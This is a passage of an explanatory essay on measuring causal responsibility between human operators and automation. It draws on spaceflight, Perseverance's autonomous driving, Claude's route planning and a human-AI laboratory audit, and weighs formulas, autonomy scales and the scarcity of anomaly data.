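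In practice the drop is less sudden, because evidence varies in strength and a very clear camera image can outweigh even good software. Douer and Meyer model this with an autonomous weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, while an operator makes the final choice. They describe both parties by their detection sensitivity, which is the distance between the average readings with and without a target, measured in standard deviations. A rational operator uses two thresholds, because she needs less evidence of her own to engage an object the machine has flagged as a target than one it hasn't. As the machine improves, the thresholds move further apart, until her own evidence is rarely strong enough to change the result.

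In the numerical example, the operator's share falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and it is close to zero when the machine is more than three times as sensitive. If the two are equally sensitive, her share is 60–80% when both are poor, because a poor machine gives her little reason to change her mind, and 40–60% when both are good.

The operator's share can recover if she and the designers want different things. With a machine three times as sensitive as she is, her share rises from less than 10% to 40–50% when their thresholds for action differ by a factor of more than ten. A docking alarm might behave like this if its designers feared a collision above all and set it to signal an abort at the slightest doubt, while a crew short of propellant had good reason to continue. The crew would then often overrule the alarm, even if it detected faults much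 better than they did.

### Agreement without influence

The table of camera and software accuracy also shows a problem with calling the share causal. In its first three rows, the operator follows the camera every time, so switching off the software would not change how any approach ends. Yet her share falls from 1.00 to 0.76, because better software more often displays what she was going to do anyway. Even an operator who never made a mistake and never looked at the display would have a share of only 0.72 if the software were right 80% of the time.

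The formula measures how well the software's output predicts the outcome, so it doesn't distinguish between an operator who followed the software and one who agreed with it because both were watching the same ship. Douer and Meyer say that the human's share approaches 1 as her ability increasingly exceeds the machine's. Their proof assumes that when an operator relies only on her own judgement, her choices are statistically independent of the machine's output. This is true if the machine is useless, but a machine that is merely worse than she is will still agree with her more often than chance would predict, so her share will stay below 1.

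The share is still useful to a designer who wants to know how much would change if the software replaced the operator. In the 85% row, the software alone would have chosen the same action in 78% of approaches. An investigator who wants to know what caused a particular abort needs something else.

An investigator could use a structural causal model, a set of equations that specify which variables directly affect which. The investigator changes one variable, such as the alarm's display, and recalculates the rest. If the outcome stays the same, the display had no influence on it. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) uses such models to calculate how blameworthy an action is compared with an alternative, given what each party knew. But the investigator has to specify in the model whether the operator was using the display, and the log may not show this.

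### Attentive and careless operators

Suppose an alarm is wrong once in 10,000 approaches, and an operator checks it every time and would catch that error. Over 100 approaches she will almost certainly agree with it every time, and her measured share will be 0. A careless operator who never checked would get the same score. Even if an investigator knew the true probabilities and included the rare error, the attentive operator's share would be only about 0.0015. The formula weights a disagreement with the alarm by how unusual it is, regardless of whether it saved the ship.

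This can happen in ordinary work. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, calculated a share of zero for a dairy worker whose best policy was always to obey a very reliable alarm, even when he suspected it was false.

The opposite error is to give a high score to someone who contributes nothing useful. Suppose the docking software is right 95% of the time, and two operators, Ana and Ben, each overrule it in 5% of approaches. Ana overrules it exactly when it is wrong, so all her approaches end correctly. Ben overrules it at random, usually when it is right, so only 90.5% of his approaches end correctly. That is worse than the software alone, but both operators get a share of 0.29. If Ben ignored the alarm and decided every approach by coin toss, his share would be 1.00.

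Douer and Meyer's weapon example excludes Ben, because its operator is perfectly rational and knows how good the machine is, so she would never depart from it at random. Their general model can include him, since Douer and Meyer say it requires no particular assumptions about human rationality or behaviour. Its assumption of no internal noise doesn't rule Ben out either, because they use it to credit the human with whatever the automation doesn't explain, including his coin tosses.

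Real people can resemble Ben to some degree. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports an experiment in which the less accurate participants had an average share of 46% with an accurate aid, when the optimum was 12%. They would have done better by simply obeying the aid. To tell Ana from Ben, an investigator should therefore compare how often the joint system was right with how often the software would have been right alone.

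### Learning, unknown probabilities and time

The formula assumes that the joint system is stationary, meaning that its probabilities don't change, and ergodic, meaning that a long enough record reveals them. A crew that is still learning to use its software breaks the first assumption. Suppose an operator departs from the alarm in 20% of her first 50 approaches and never in the next 50. Her share is 0.72 in the first half and 0 in the second. Pooling all 100 approaches gives a departure rate of 10% and a share of 0.47, which matches neither half nor their average.

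Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation at different times to see whether the result stabilises. That works for an operator whose behaviour eventually becomes steady, but it would be of little use if the software were updated or the crew grew more tired during the mission.

The investigator also has to know the probabilities, and small errors in them matter most when departures are rare. An operator who departs from the alarm in 1 out of 100 approaches has a share of 0.08, and one more departure raises it to 0.14. Douer and Meyer recommend testing how much the result changes when the inputs do. They add that a rough comparison of the human's and the machine's abilities may be enough, since it can narrow the share to a limited range.

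The formula leaves out time, so an operator who had 15 minutes to study an alarm gets the same score as one who had three seconds, if their choices follow the same pattern. The score is also the same whether the operator has to approve an action before it goes ahead or only has the chance to stop it. This follows from leaving out time and assuming that the operator responds the same way under both arrangements, but Douer and Meyer take it as evidence that the two differ less than people think.

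People may respond differently depending on how designers present the automation's role. Saad and Meyer (2025), in *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, tested 400 participants and found that those who supervised an automated decision-maker tended to contribute less than those who received its output as advice. The model, adapted to include how the role is presented, generally predicted what participants did.

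### Measures for past events

The original model was meant to help designers predict an operator's average share before they build a system. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, added three measures for investigators. The simplest applies the same formula to a record of repeated events. An investigator counts how often each combination of software output and final action occurred, and uses these frequencies as the probabilities. She can limit the count to a period when behaviour was steady.

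This measure doesn't work for a single event, because one approach provides only one software output and one action, which isn't enough to calculate frequencies. An older measure by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern does. It gives a party a score of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that party's action became decisive. If a pilot and an automatic abort could each have prevented a collision, removing the abort would make the pilot's action decisive, so N is 1 and his score is 1/2. Douer and Meyer set this older measure aside in their first paper because it ignores probability and because people and machines can seldom fully substitute for each other.

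For single events, they instead ask where the operator's information came from and whether she acted sensibly on it. They consider only cases where her choice determined the action. If the software acted entirely by itself, as in automatic emergency braking, they give the human a share of zero.

#### Where the information came from

The information share compares three estimates of the probability that something is wrong. One uses only the software's output, one uses only what the operator observed herself, and one combines the two in the best possible way.

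information share = D(combined, software) / [D(combined, software) + D(combined, own)]

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no possible outcome in common. If the combined estimate is the same as the software's, the operator's observations added nothing and her information share is 0. If it is the same as her own, the share is 1.

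Douer and Meyer's abstract worked example can be restated as a docking. A fault that calls for an abort is present in 20% of approaches. The software reports a fault, which by itself would make the probability 72%. The operator sees strong signs that all is well, which by themselves would make it 1%. The combined estimate is 8%, and the operator's information share is 79%. Her share is this high, although the software is usually the better detector, because her evidence was unusually clear this time.

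These estimates are what a rational operator would have concluded, because nobody can observe what the operator actually thought. The share also may not show how useful the other source was. If both distances are small, either source alone would have led to nearly the same estimate, so Douer and Meyer recommend reporting the distances as well as the ratio.

#### Whether the choice was reasonable

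The reasonability score compares the expected value of the operator's choice with that of the best choice open to her:

reasonability = e^(U(chosen) − U(best))

Here U is the expected value of an action, given everything she knew at the time. In the docking version of the example, a correct choice scores 10 points, an unnecessary abort scores −10 and continuing despite a fault scores −20. With an 8% chance of a fault, continuing has an expected value of 0.08 × (−20) + 0.92 × 10 = 7.6, and aborting has an expected value of −8.4.

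The operator continues, which is the best choice, so her reasonability is 1. But there was a fault after all, and she loses 20 points. The information share shows that she relied mainly on her own observations, and the reasonability score shows that she was right to do so. An investigator who knew only that she had overruled a correct warning would probably have judged her more harshly.

The score for the choice she rejected is less informative. Aborting was worth 16 points less than continuing, so its score is e^(−16), which is practically 0. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that most scores are very close to 0 or 1. The score also depends on the unit. If the investigator counted the same values in tens of points, the gap would be 1.6 and aborting would score 0.20. The formula can reliably identify the best choice, but the scores of the other choices mean little unless there is a good reason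 for the scale.

### Decisions that unfold over time

During Starliner's approach, Wilmore had to reconsider what to do each time a thruster failed. In *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, Saad and Meyer (2023) developed a model for decisions like these, made while conditions change. The model is based on causation strength, roughly how strongly a cause affects the chance of its effect. They applied it to an operator who repeatedly classifies something into one of two categories with the help of automation.

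Saad and Meyer found that automation has to be a very good detector to have much influence on the operator, but even then it is unlikely to change the mind of an operator who is a very good detector herself. The operator's share is therefore sensitive to changes in her own ability, for instance when she gets tired. They call this a "Responsibility Cliff".

The camera example shows how such a cliff could arise, even with the simpler formula. When the software is right 85% of the time and the operator 90%, she should follow the camera, and her share is 0.76. If tiredness reduces her accuracy to 80%, she should follow the software, and her share drops to 0. But if she doesn't notice that she is tired and keeps following the camera, her extra mistakes will make her disagree with the software more often, and her measured share will rise to 0.87.

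In an experiment described in *Aided Decision Processes in Dynamic Events* (2025), participants made decisions in several connected stages and mostly settled on an answer in the first. They also relied on their own estimate of the automated aid's accuracy, which was not necessarily correct. If pilots behave similarly, a log of the last minute before docking would miss the period when the software influenced them most.

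Other researchers have tried to measure causal responsibility without entropy. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Siebert and colleagues, 2025) bases its measure on how much one party's movement reduces the actions still open to another. A capsule that drifted across another ship's path and left it only one way to escape would have a large share of the causal responsibility for what that ship did next. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) applies the idea to groups. This approach suits ships that share the space around a station better than it suits a pilot and software that share one set of thrusters. George and colleagues cite Douer and Meyer's model, but direct criticism of its formula still seems scarce.

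### What a space mission would have to supply

| Measure | What an investigator would need |
|---|---|
| Average share | Many comparable approaches with the same crew and software, and a log of every software output and final action |
| Information share | How often the fault occurs, how often the software detects it or raises a false alarm, what the operator saw, and how likely she was to see it with and without the fault |
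| Reasonability | The combined estimate from the information share, and a value for every possible result |
| Saad and Meyer's dynamic model | How well the operator and the software could detect a fault at each stage of the event |

Few missions repeat the same operation often enough to provide an average share. If every approach in the record went ahead, H(Z) is 0 and the formula fails because it divides by zero. An investigator would then know nothing about the crew's share and could not conclude that it was zero.

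The Artemis II cabin warning is a better candidate for the information share, because it was a single event and the crew had a pressure reading to compare with the software's message. An investigator would first have to estimate how often cabins leak at that stage of a flight and how often the software raises a false alarm, and a new spacecraft has little flight history from which to estimate either. Douer and Meyer's calculation also assumes that the human and the software observe different, uncorrelated properties of the situation, which would be false if the warning and the crew's reading came from the same sensor.

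For the reasonability score, someone would also have to decide how much worse it is to lose a crew than to cancel a flight around the Moon. This affects which choice counts as best, so the investigator should use the values that applied before the flight. If she chose them after learning that the cabin was sound, she could make almost any decision look reasonable.

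## Other measures: autonomy levels, shares of work and records of contributions

Douer and Meyer's formulas need probabilities that are seldom available for a space mission. Other numbers are easier to get, such as the autonomy level in a design document or the distance a rover drove by itself. Each measures something narrower than who did the work, though people often interpret it as showing that.

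### Autonomy levels

The best-known scale goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. The version in Sheridan's 1992 book on telerobotics has ten levels. At level 1 a person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers her every possible action, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 only one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if she approves, and at level 6 it does so unless she vetoes it within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then always informs her, at level 8 it informs her only if she asks, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it acts without taking any account of her.

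Proud, Hart and Mrozinski (2003), three engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center, noticed that this scale ranks two different things. Levels 2 to 4 concern who makes a decision, and levels 5 to 9 concern how the computer carries it out. Their paper, *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*, replaces the single scale with four scales of eight levels each. The four stages come from John Boyd's account of military decision-making, in which "orient" means working out what the data imply. These are four of the eight levels, slightly simplified:

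| Level | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person gathers and monitors all the data | A person does all the analysis | A person ranks the options without help | Only a person can act |
| 3 | The computer displays everything, and a person monitors it | The computer analyses, and a person interprets | Both rank the options, and the person's ranking takes priority | The computer acts after a person approves |
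| 5 | The computer filters what it displays | The computer interprets, and a person stands by | The computer ranks the options and displays its reasons | The computer acts unless a person vetoes it in time |
| 8 | The computer displays no data | The computer displays no results | The computer ranks the options without displaying them | The computer acts, and nobody can intervene |

Proud and his colleagues were designing flight-management software for the Orbital Space Plane, a crewed vehicle that NASA later cancelled. For each function, designers answered 35 questions, such as how much time there would be to act and how well a person could understand the computer's output. Some answers gave the highest level of autonomy that people would trust, others gave the highest level worth paying for, and the designers chose the lower of the two. In the first results, functions used during ascent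 had the highest levels, because there may be only milliseconds to act. Deciding tended to have the lowest level in every phase of flight.

The team had not yet calibrated the questionnaire, so a score of 5 might not correspond to level 5 on the scale. Proud and colleagues also warned that a 5 for acting doesn't involve the same costs or training as a 5 for orienting, so an average of the four columns would mean little. NASA later created a Function-specific Level of Autonomy and Automation Tool. *Methodology for prototyping increased levels of automation for spacecraft rendezvous functions* discusses this tool in connection with the Crew Exploration Vehicle, the capsule that became Orion.

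These levels describe what designers permit. An engineer who redraws half a route before approving it and one who approves it after a glance are both working at level 3 for acting. A function could also be at level 8 for acting and never act. Proud and his colleagues expected that their software would not have to act on a perfectly normal flight, because the ordinary guidance system would keep carrying out its programmed commands.

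The scale also treats "the human" as one party. Proud and his colleagues left the division of work between the ground and the spacecraft for a later version. On Starliner, the software shut off thrusters by itself and people could reverse this afterwards, which resembles level 6 for acting. An investigator couldn't tell from the level that the override came from Houston while Wilmore kept his hands off the controls.

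An autonomy level can still rule out some claims about who did what. If only a person could open a valve, the software did not open it. At levels where both can act, an investigator needs a record of what each did.

### Distance driven autonomously

A rover's driving log comes closer to such a record, because it covers what the rover did on Mars. Maimone and colleagues write that Perseverance had done "over 90%" of its driving autonomously by 11 December 2025. The same paper breaks down the total of about 42.3 kilometres by driving mode:

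| What the rover does in this mode | Distance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Finds its own way around hazards and around zones that people have marked as off limits | 31,857 m | 75.28% |
| Follows the path sent from Earth | 9,911 m | 23.42% |
| Follows the path but stops at obstacles | 257 m | 0.61% |

Maimone and his colleagues call the first mode the standard autonomous one, but it accounts for only three quarters of the distance. To reach 90%, they would also have to count more than six kilometres of the other driving. They may be including stretches where the software analysed the terrain without steering, but they don't explain the difference. Anyone who quotes a percentage should therefore say which driving it counts. The first mode's share is almost the same by time, at about 74% of the driving hours in the table.

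Even the lower figure partly measures what the rover was permitted to do. A metre counts as autonomous if the rover was free to avoid hazards, whether or not there were any. On open ground it could drive straight towards the next waypoint, much as it would if it were following a path sent from Earth.

On 2 April 2023 the rover set a one-day record of 347.69 metres. It reportedly drove 331.74 metres (95%) autonomously, though Maimone and his colleagues give only the total distance. The rover broke that record on 19 June 2025 by driving 411.7 metres, 403 of them (98%) in the standard autonomous mode. Maimone and his colleagues say the operations team made this long drive possible. The team had the rover start as soon as its motors were warm enough. The team also took the tilt of the ground into account to keep the Sun out of the cameras' view, so that the rover could drive until late in the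 day. The 98% measures only the share of the distance driven autonomously, so it leaves out the team's work.

Measuring by distance also gives easy and difficult ground the same weight. Between 20 March and 24 May 2024, Perseverance could not use its self-driving software because the slopes were too steep or the rocks too dense. The team had to find a way through without it, and probably covered fewer metres for each hour of planning. The software's share was zero that spring partly because engineers had chosen a cautious slope limit of 16 degrees, based on how a test rover performed in pure sand. They later changed this and other settings.

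The software's share also depends on the function. The rover's software kept track of position on more than 99% of the driving by using visual odometry, which compares successive pictures to work out how far the rover has moved. It was free to steer on about 75% of the driving.

### Counting ideas and decisions

Distance doesn't measure what people and machines contribute by thinking. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) tried to count those contributions in a laboratory. One scientist and a team of AI agents used an X-ray beam at Brookhaven National Laboratory to map thin films of tiny particles. Because the beam measures one small spot at a time, the team had to keep choosing where to measure next. A lead agent turned the scientist's goals into tasks for four specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the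 data, chose the next spot and wrote reports. The work took three sessions and more than 50 hours.

The researchers kept every message between the scientist and the agents, and among the agents. An AI auditor then searched the messages for ideas, decisions, findings and corrections, and credited each to one participant. If someone repeated an idea, the auditor still credited whoever had it first.

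| Contribution | Who gets the credit | Lead agent's share | Human's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Whoever proposed it | 49–57% | 20–21% |
| Decision | Whoever made it | 53–58% | 31–38% |
| Finding | Whoever first established it | 44–59% | 2–3% |
| Correction | Whoever first caught the error | 41–48% | 9–20% |

The ranges cover the three sessions, and the specialist agents account for the rest. By these figures, the lead agent contributed more than twice as many ideas as the scientist. But the scientist wrote 58–72% of the messages whose main purpose was to put forward an idea, while writing less than 1% of all the text. In the third session, the lead agent wrote only 42 such messages, yet the auditor credited it with 283 ideas. Counting this way can give an agent that lists five options in one message five times as much credit as a scientist who changes the goal of the experiment in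 one sentence.

Luthra and colleagues therefore also tracked what happened to each idea. Between 48% and 61% of the scientist's ideas led to a change in the code, compared with 36–45% of the lead agent's. This suggests that the scientist's ideas had more effect, but not necessarily that they were better. The agents were there to carry out the scientist's instructions, and the audit counts an instruction that raises a new action as both an idea and a decision. Half of the scientist's 108 ideas in the third session were such instructions, so a high success rate partly reflects authority.

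The decision shares also don't show how much the participants relied on one another. About half of all decisions (44–52%) used another participant's idea, finding or correction, as did 52–62% of the human's decisions. In one case, the human scientist noticed on a plot that the measured points were 0.05 millimetres apart, although the team had set the minimum step to 0.01 millimetres. The lead agent had already confirmed that the setting was correct. The agent responsible for choosing the spots then found that the program was not applying the setting and fixed the code. The scientist gets credit for the correction, but the audit separately records who made the fix.

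An investigator who applied these rules to the rattling pump would credit the controller with the finding, because she concluded that the bearing was worn. The astronaut who heard the rattle would at best appear in a link to that finding. A percentage leaves out these links, which are the more informative part of the record.

#### The auditor was an AI model

The agents ran mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, and the auditor on Claude Opus 5.5, a later model from the same company. To guard against errors and bias, the researchers hid each message's sender from the auditor when it classified the message's purpose, and they required separate runs with differently worded instructions to confirm most of its judgements. Two human annotators and two OpenAI models also checked samples.

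The OpenAI models agreed with the auditor more often than people did. In a sample of 86 contributions, each OpenAI model chose the same category as the auditor 91% of the time, compared with 66% for a human annotator. The OpenAI models also confirmed 84% and 87% of 450 randomly chosen decision records, including who deserved the credit for each step, while the human confirmed 8 of 13. Thirteen records are too few to establish much, but the pattern is a reason to worry about treating agreement between AI models as independent confirmation.

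Some of the disagreement arises because the models and the people read the definitions differently. In another sample, the auditor judged that 90% of messages involved interpretation or judgement, while the two people said 65% and 49%. The models applied this label if a message contained any interpretation, as the instructions specified, whereas the people tended to apply it only if interpretation was the main content. Luthra and colleagues don't treat either reading as the truth. When they recalculated one of their main results using only the records that both OpenAI models confirmed, the proportion of decisions that used someone else's input fell only slightly, to 37–46%.

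The audit can count only contributions that appeared in a message. If the scientist looked at a plot, considered stopping and decided to carry on, the messages may contain no trace of it. They also omit the work of the experts who wrote the agents' background instructions before the sessions, with help from language models. On a spacecraft, the same method would leave out the designers. Because all three sessions involved one scientist at one instrument, we can't infer much from the percentages about how other teams would divide their work.

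### Taking one party away

The audit traces what the participants said, but Luthra and colleagues didn't repeat a session without the lead agent to see how much worse the result would be. A removal test makes this comparison, which gave both the pilot and the automatic abort zero in the imagined Starliner collision:

human's removal effect = v(both) − v(machine alone)

Here v is the probability of success. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids that double zero by imagining that the parties join one at a time. It measures how much each adds on joining, then averages over all the possible orders. With two parties there are only two orders, so

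human's Shapley value = ½ [v(human alone) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(machine alone)]

In an invented example, a crew and a diagnostic program try to find faults, and v(neither) is 0. The crew alone succeeds 70% of the time. Compare what happens with a weak program and with a strong one:

| | Weak machine | Strong machine |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Machine alone | 0.50 | 0.90 |
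| Both together | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Removal effects (human, machine) | 0.35, 0.15 | 0.05, 0.25 |
| Human share by removal | 70% | 17% |
| Shapley values (human, machine) | 0.525, 0.325 | 0.375, 0.575 |
| Human share by Shapley | 62% | 39% |

Each party's removal share is its effect divided by the sum of the two effects. With the weak machine, the human's share is 0.35 / 0.50, or 70%. The Shapley values already add up to the team's success rate, so her Shapley share is 0.525 / 0.85, or 62%. With the strong machine the two methods differ much more, giving her a removal share of 17% and a Shapley share of 39%.

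Removal effects and the Shapley value differ in how they treat success that either party could have achieved alone. With the strong machine, the team succeeds 95% of the time, but the removal effects add up to only 0.30. The other 0.65 would remain if either one left. Removal effects ignore it, while the Shapley value splits it equally, giving the human 0.325 on top of her removal effect of 0.05. The equal split comes from averaging over the two orders in which the parties could join, not from evidence about who found the faults.

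The two methods disagree in this example, but a stronger machine doesn't always make them disagree. If the machine's success rate were 0.70, the same as the human's, and together they reached 0.90, both methods would give the human a 50% share, even though this machine is better than the weak one. The methods also agree when the joint success rate equals the sum of the separate rates. For example, if the human alone succeeds at a rate of 0.40, the machine alone at 0.30, and both together at 0.70, the human's share is 57% by either method.

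Both methods depend on what "alone" means. A crew that has trained for years with a program may do badly when it is first switched off, and better after practising without it. If practice raised the crew's success rate without the program from 0.70 to 0.80 in the strong-machine case, the human share would rise from 17% to 25% by removal and from 39% to 45% by Shapley. The shares would rise even if the crew and program worked together exactly as before and still succeeded 95% of the time.

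Shapley shares also depend on how the investigator divides the system into parties. In the imagined collision, the pilot and the automatic abort each get half. If the investigator counts the abort's main and backup computers as separate parties, each able to stop the ship alone, the pilot's share drops to a third. The formula doesn't specify which division to use, so she would have to justify hers before comparing the shares.

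### Four scores for the same drives

Claude set most of the waypoints for the two drives in December 2025, which covered 456 metres in all, and engineers approved the commands. The share of the work credited to each depends on what one counts.

**Distance.** Nobody seems to have published how many of these metres the rover drove in its standard autonomous mode. The earlier estimate for 10 December, based on the rover's longest drives in its other two modes, was at least 114 metres. The same method gives at least 78 metres for 8 December, for a total of at least 192 of these metres, or 42%. This ignores the 0.7% of the mission's driving that Maimone and his colleagues don't assign to any of the modes. The true share could be much higher.

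None of the driving counts as Claude's by this measure, because Claude did not steer. ARY News' *NASA uses Anthropic’s Claude AI to navigate Perseverance rover on Mars* (2026) called the drives the first time a language model had "piloted" a car-sized robot, which credits Claude with the onboard software's work. Another problem is that the measure contrasts driving that the rover directs with driving along a path from Earth, which people used to plan. In December, Claude planned most of that path. Driving that isn't autonomous by JPL's definition may therefore still follow a route that an AI model chose.

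Measured by the number of waypoints, Claude did nearly all the work. Neither JPL nor Anthropic seems to have published that number, but if Claude's ten-metre segments had covered all 456 metres, there would have been about 46 waypoints. If the engineers had replaced four of them, Claude's share would be 91%. This measure gives a waypoint on open ground the same weight as one in the narrow corridor.

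People approved every command before it was sent to Mars, so their share of approvals is 100%. The share would have been the same whether they had checked every line or none. It excludes the onboard software's choices between waypoints, since nobody approved those one by one.

R&D World repeats the engineers' estimate that planning takes half as long with Claude, but gives no hours. Suppose planning used to take four hours and now takes two, with Claude running for ten minutes and the engineers working for the rest. People then account for 92% of the time spent, but Claude gets credit for the two hours saved. It is unclear whether the estimate includes the time the engineers spent gathering the driving data and experience that Claude needed.

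| What one counts | Who gets the credit | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Metres driven in the standard autonomous mode | Onboard software, for at least 42% | Who chose the route |
| Waypoints set | Claude, for nearly all | How much each waypoint mattered |
| Commands approved | Engineers, for all | How closely they checked |
| Planning time spent | Engineers, probably for most | What each hour achieved |
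| Planning time saved | Claude, for about half the former total | The work of preparing its data |

Averaging the scores would not help an agency decide how many route planners to employ, because the agency would need to know how much time was saved. It also would not help an investigator looking into a rover stuck in the corridor, who would need to know who set that particular waypoint.

A removal test would give yet another answer. The rover would have stayed parked without the engineers, but without Claude they would probably have planned the drives themselves, as they had for almost five years. Planning would have taken about twice as long, though the rover might have gone about as far. Claude could therefore have set nearly all the waypoints and still have made almost no difference to the distance.

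## Why space missions yield too little evidence

Engineers could find out what Claude adds to a rover's driving by planning some drives with it and others without it. They can't make the same comparison for emergencies on a crewed spacecraft, because emergencies are rare and nobody would withhold help from a crew in danger to measure its effect.

### How often mission control has to diagnose a fault

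Over its lifetime, the International Space Station has averaged 1.7 anomalies a year that needed urgent diagnosis by mission control's experts, according to Buckland, Parisi and colleagues in *NASA's Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture*. The rate was three to four a year in the station's early "burn-in" years. On 10 of the 11 crewed Apollo flights, the crew relied heavily on experts on the ground to deal with a significant anomaly.

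Wu, Parisi and colleagues, in *Toward Enabling Safe Earth-Independent Mission Operations*, started with faults that NASA's investigators had classed as anomalies at the time. An engineering expert marked an anomaly as significant if it affected a critical system such as power, used up an essential resource such as air, or involved uncertainty, for example because no procedure existed for it. The expert marked 35 of Apollo's 362 anomalies, about three per flight, and 33 on the space station between 2002 and 2019.

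Dividing 33 by those 18 years gives 1.8 a year. The published figure of 1.7 may come from dividing by the 19 years from the first resident crew's arrival in November 2000 to the end of 2019.

The rate is less precise than its decimal place implies, because sources differ on how many cases were urgent. Valinia, Allen and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Human Expeditions Beyond Low Earth Orbit (LEO)*, place the 33 among 67 high-priority anomalies. McTigue, Parisi and colleagues, in *Extreme Problem Solving*, start from the same 67 but count only 18 as urgent. They cite an interim report from 2020, so a later review may have raised the number. The introduction to Wu and colleagues' own paper describes all 67 as urgent. Depending on the count, the rate ranges from one a year to almost four.

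### How many events a comparison needs

Suppose a space agency wants to compare two spacecraft designs. With one, a person's intervention decides the outcome in 10% of urgent anomalies, and with the other, in 20%. By the usual standards, a study should have only a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The number of events needed for each design is then approximately

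n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution for the 5% and the 80%. For rates of 10% and 20%, n is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or 196. Collecting 196 events at 1.7 a year would take 115 years, even if the agency ran one station of each design side by side.

| Rates to tell apart | Events per design | Years at 1.7 events a year |
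|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 196 | 115 |
| 10% and 30% | 59 | 35 |
| 10% and 50% | 17 | 10 |

Only a very large difference would appear within a station's working life. Even if the agency knew that the first design's rate was exactly 10%, it would still need about 85 events from the second design, which would take 50 years.

This calculation assumes that investigators can always tell whether a person's intervention was decisive, which is hard to establish. If they misjudged one event in ten, in either direction, they would measure true rates of 10% and 20% as 18% and 26%. Because the gap would be smaller, the requirement would rise to about 417 events per design and the wait to 245 years.

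The agency could get more events by counting milder ones, but they would reveal little about who can solve a new problem. Valinia and colleagues report an average of 29 alarms a year on the station that require immediate action by the crew or the ground. At that rate, 196 would occur in less than seven years. But NASA has a planned response for the vast majority of anomalies, so a study of these alarms would mostly measure how well people and software carry out procedures that someone else wrote.

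### People get the hardest cases

Wu and Vera focused on anomalies that a spacecraft's fault-detection software cannot handle, which they describe as fairly rare. If the software handles the easier faults by itself, people are left with the harder ones, so comparing their success rate with the software's is misleading.

Suppose 1,000 faults occur. The software fixes 950 and leaves 50 to people, who fix 30. The software's success rate is 95% and the people's is 60%. But the people never tried the 950 easier faults. If they could have fixed 99% of those, they would have fixed about 970 of the 1,000 without the software, more than the 950 it fixed without them.

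Now suppose engineers improve the software so that it also fixes the 20 easiest of the remaining 50 faults. People used to fix 18 of those 20. They now receive only the 30 hardest faults and still fix 12, so their success rate falls from 60% to 40% even though their skill hasn't changed. A manager who looked only at the rates might conclude that the crews were getting worse.

An investigator can correct for this by grouping faults by difficulty and comparing people and software within each group. But with 33 events, most groups would be tiny, and the hardest might contain no faults that the software solved.

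NASA's list of urgent anomalies can't be used to estimate how often spacecraft need human expertise, because some events were included precisely because they needed it. One reason the expert could mark an anomaly as significant was that nobody had a procedure for it and someone had to work out the cause.

### Pooling events and reading the records

Even events collected over a century would not be a uniform sample. If the station had three to four urgent anomalies a year in its first six years, those years account for 18 to 24 of the 33, which leaves about one a year afterwards. A new vehicle has more anomalies, but its engineers are also still learning about it and correcting its faults. Crews change, and updates can alter the software between anomalies. Pooling the events would average across different systems, possibly none of which still exists.

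Better use of old records would help a little. NASA's *International Space Station (ISS) Anomalies Trending Study* aimed to combine separate data sets and make the station's anomaly history easier for outside specialists to search. Software faults are less well documented. *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* (Prokop, 2024) notes that very little literature describes software errors in real-time avionics, the electronics that fly a vehicle. Without error rates for this software, an investigator can't calculate a measure such as Douer and Meyer's information share.

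Records of a single event can also give a lopsided picture. In December 2013, the station's software shut down a cooling loop that had become too cold, which put half of the station's systems in danger of overheating. Controllers chose which equipment to switch off and tried to recover the loop by remote command, while the crew mostly carried on with their planned work. The crew eventually had to replace the pump on a spacewalk. Valinia and colleagues reviewed more than 90 documents, but their timeline covers only the first two days because they were studying the immediate response. An investigator who used that timeline to divide credit between the controllers and the crew would give the crew almost none, although the controllers could not have replaced the pump without them.

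The crew and ground controllers also work from different information. The station generates about 300,000 pieces of data every ten seconds and sends 30,000 of them to Earth. According to Buckland and colleagues, the astronauts typically can't see the data that controllers monitor, and controllers sometimes operate equipment to test an idea without the crew knowing.

A long signal delay can even make the two sides' logs suggest different causes. Imagine a ship near Mars, with a one-way delay of 20 minutes:

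| Event | Time on the ship | Time on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| A valve sticks open | 12:00 | Controllers see it at 12:20 |
| The crew closes it by hand | 12:25 | Controllers see it at 12:45 |
| Controllers advise closing it by hand | Advice arrives at 12:55 | They send it at 12:35 |

The crew closed the valve half an hour before the controllers' advice reached them, but the controllers' log shows it closing ten minutes after they sent the advice, as if the crew had followed it. An investigator can correct the times by subtracting the delay, but must also work out what each side believed at each moment. In Buckland and colleagues' slides for the same paper, the controllers take about 15 minutes to study a problem, so their advice reaches a Mars crew almost an hour after the events it is based on.

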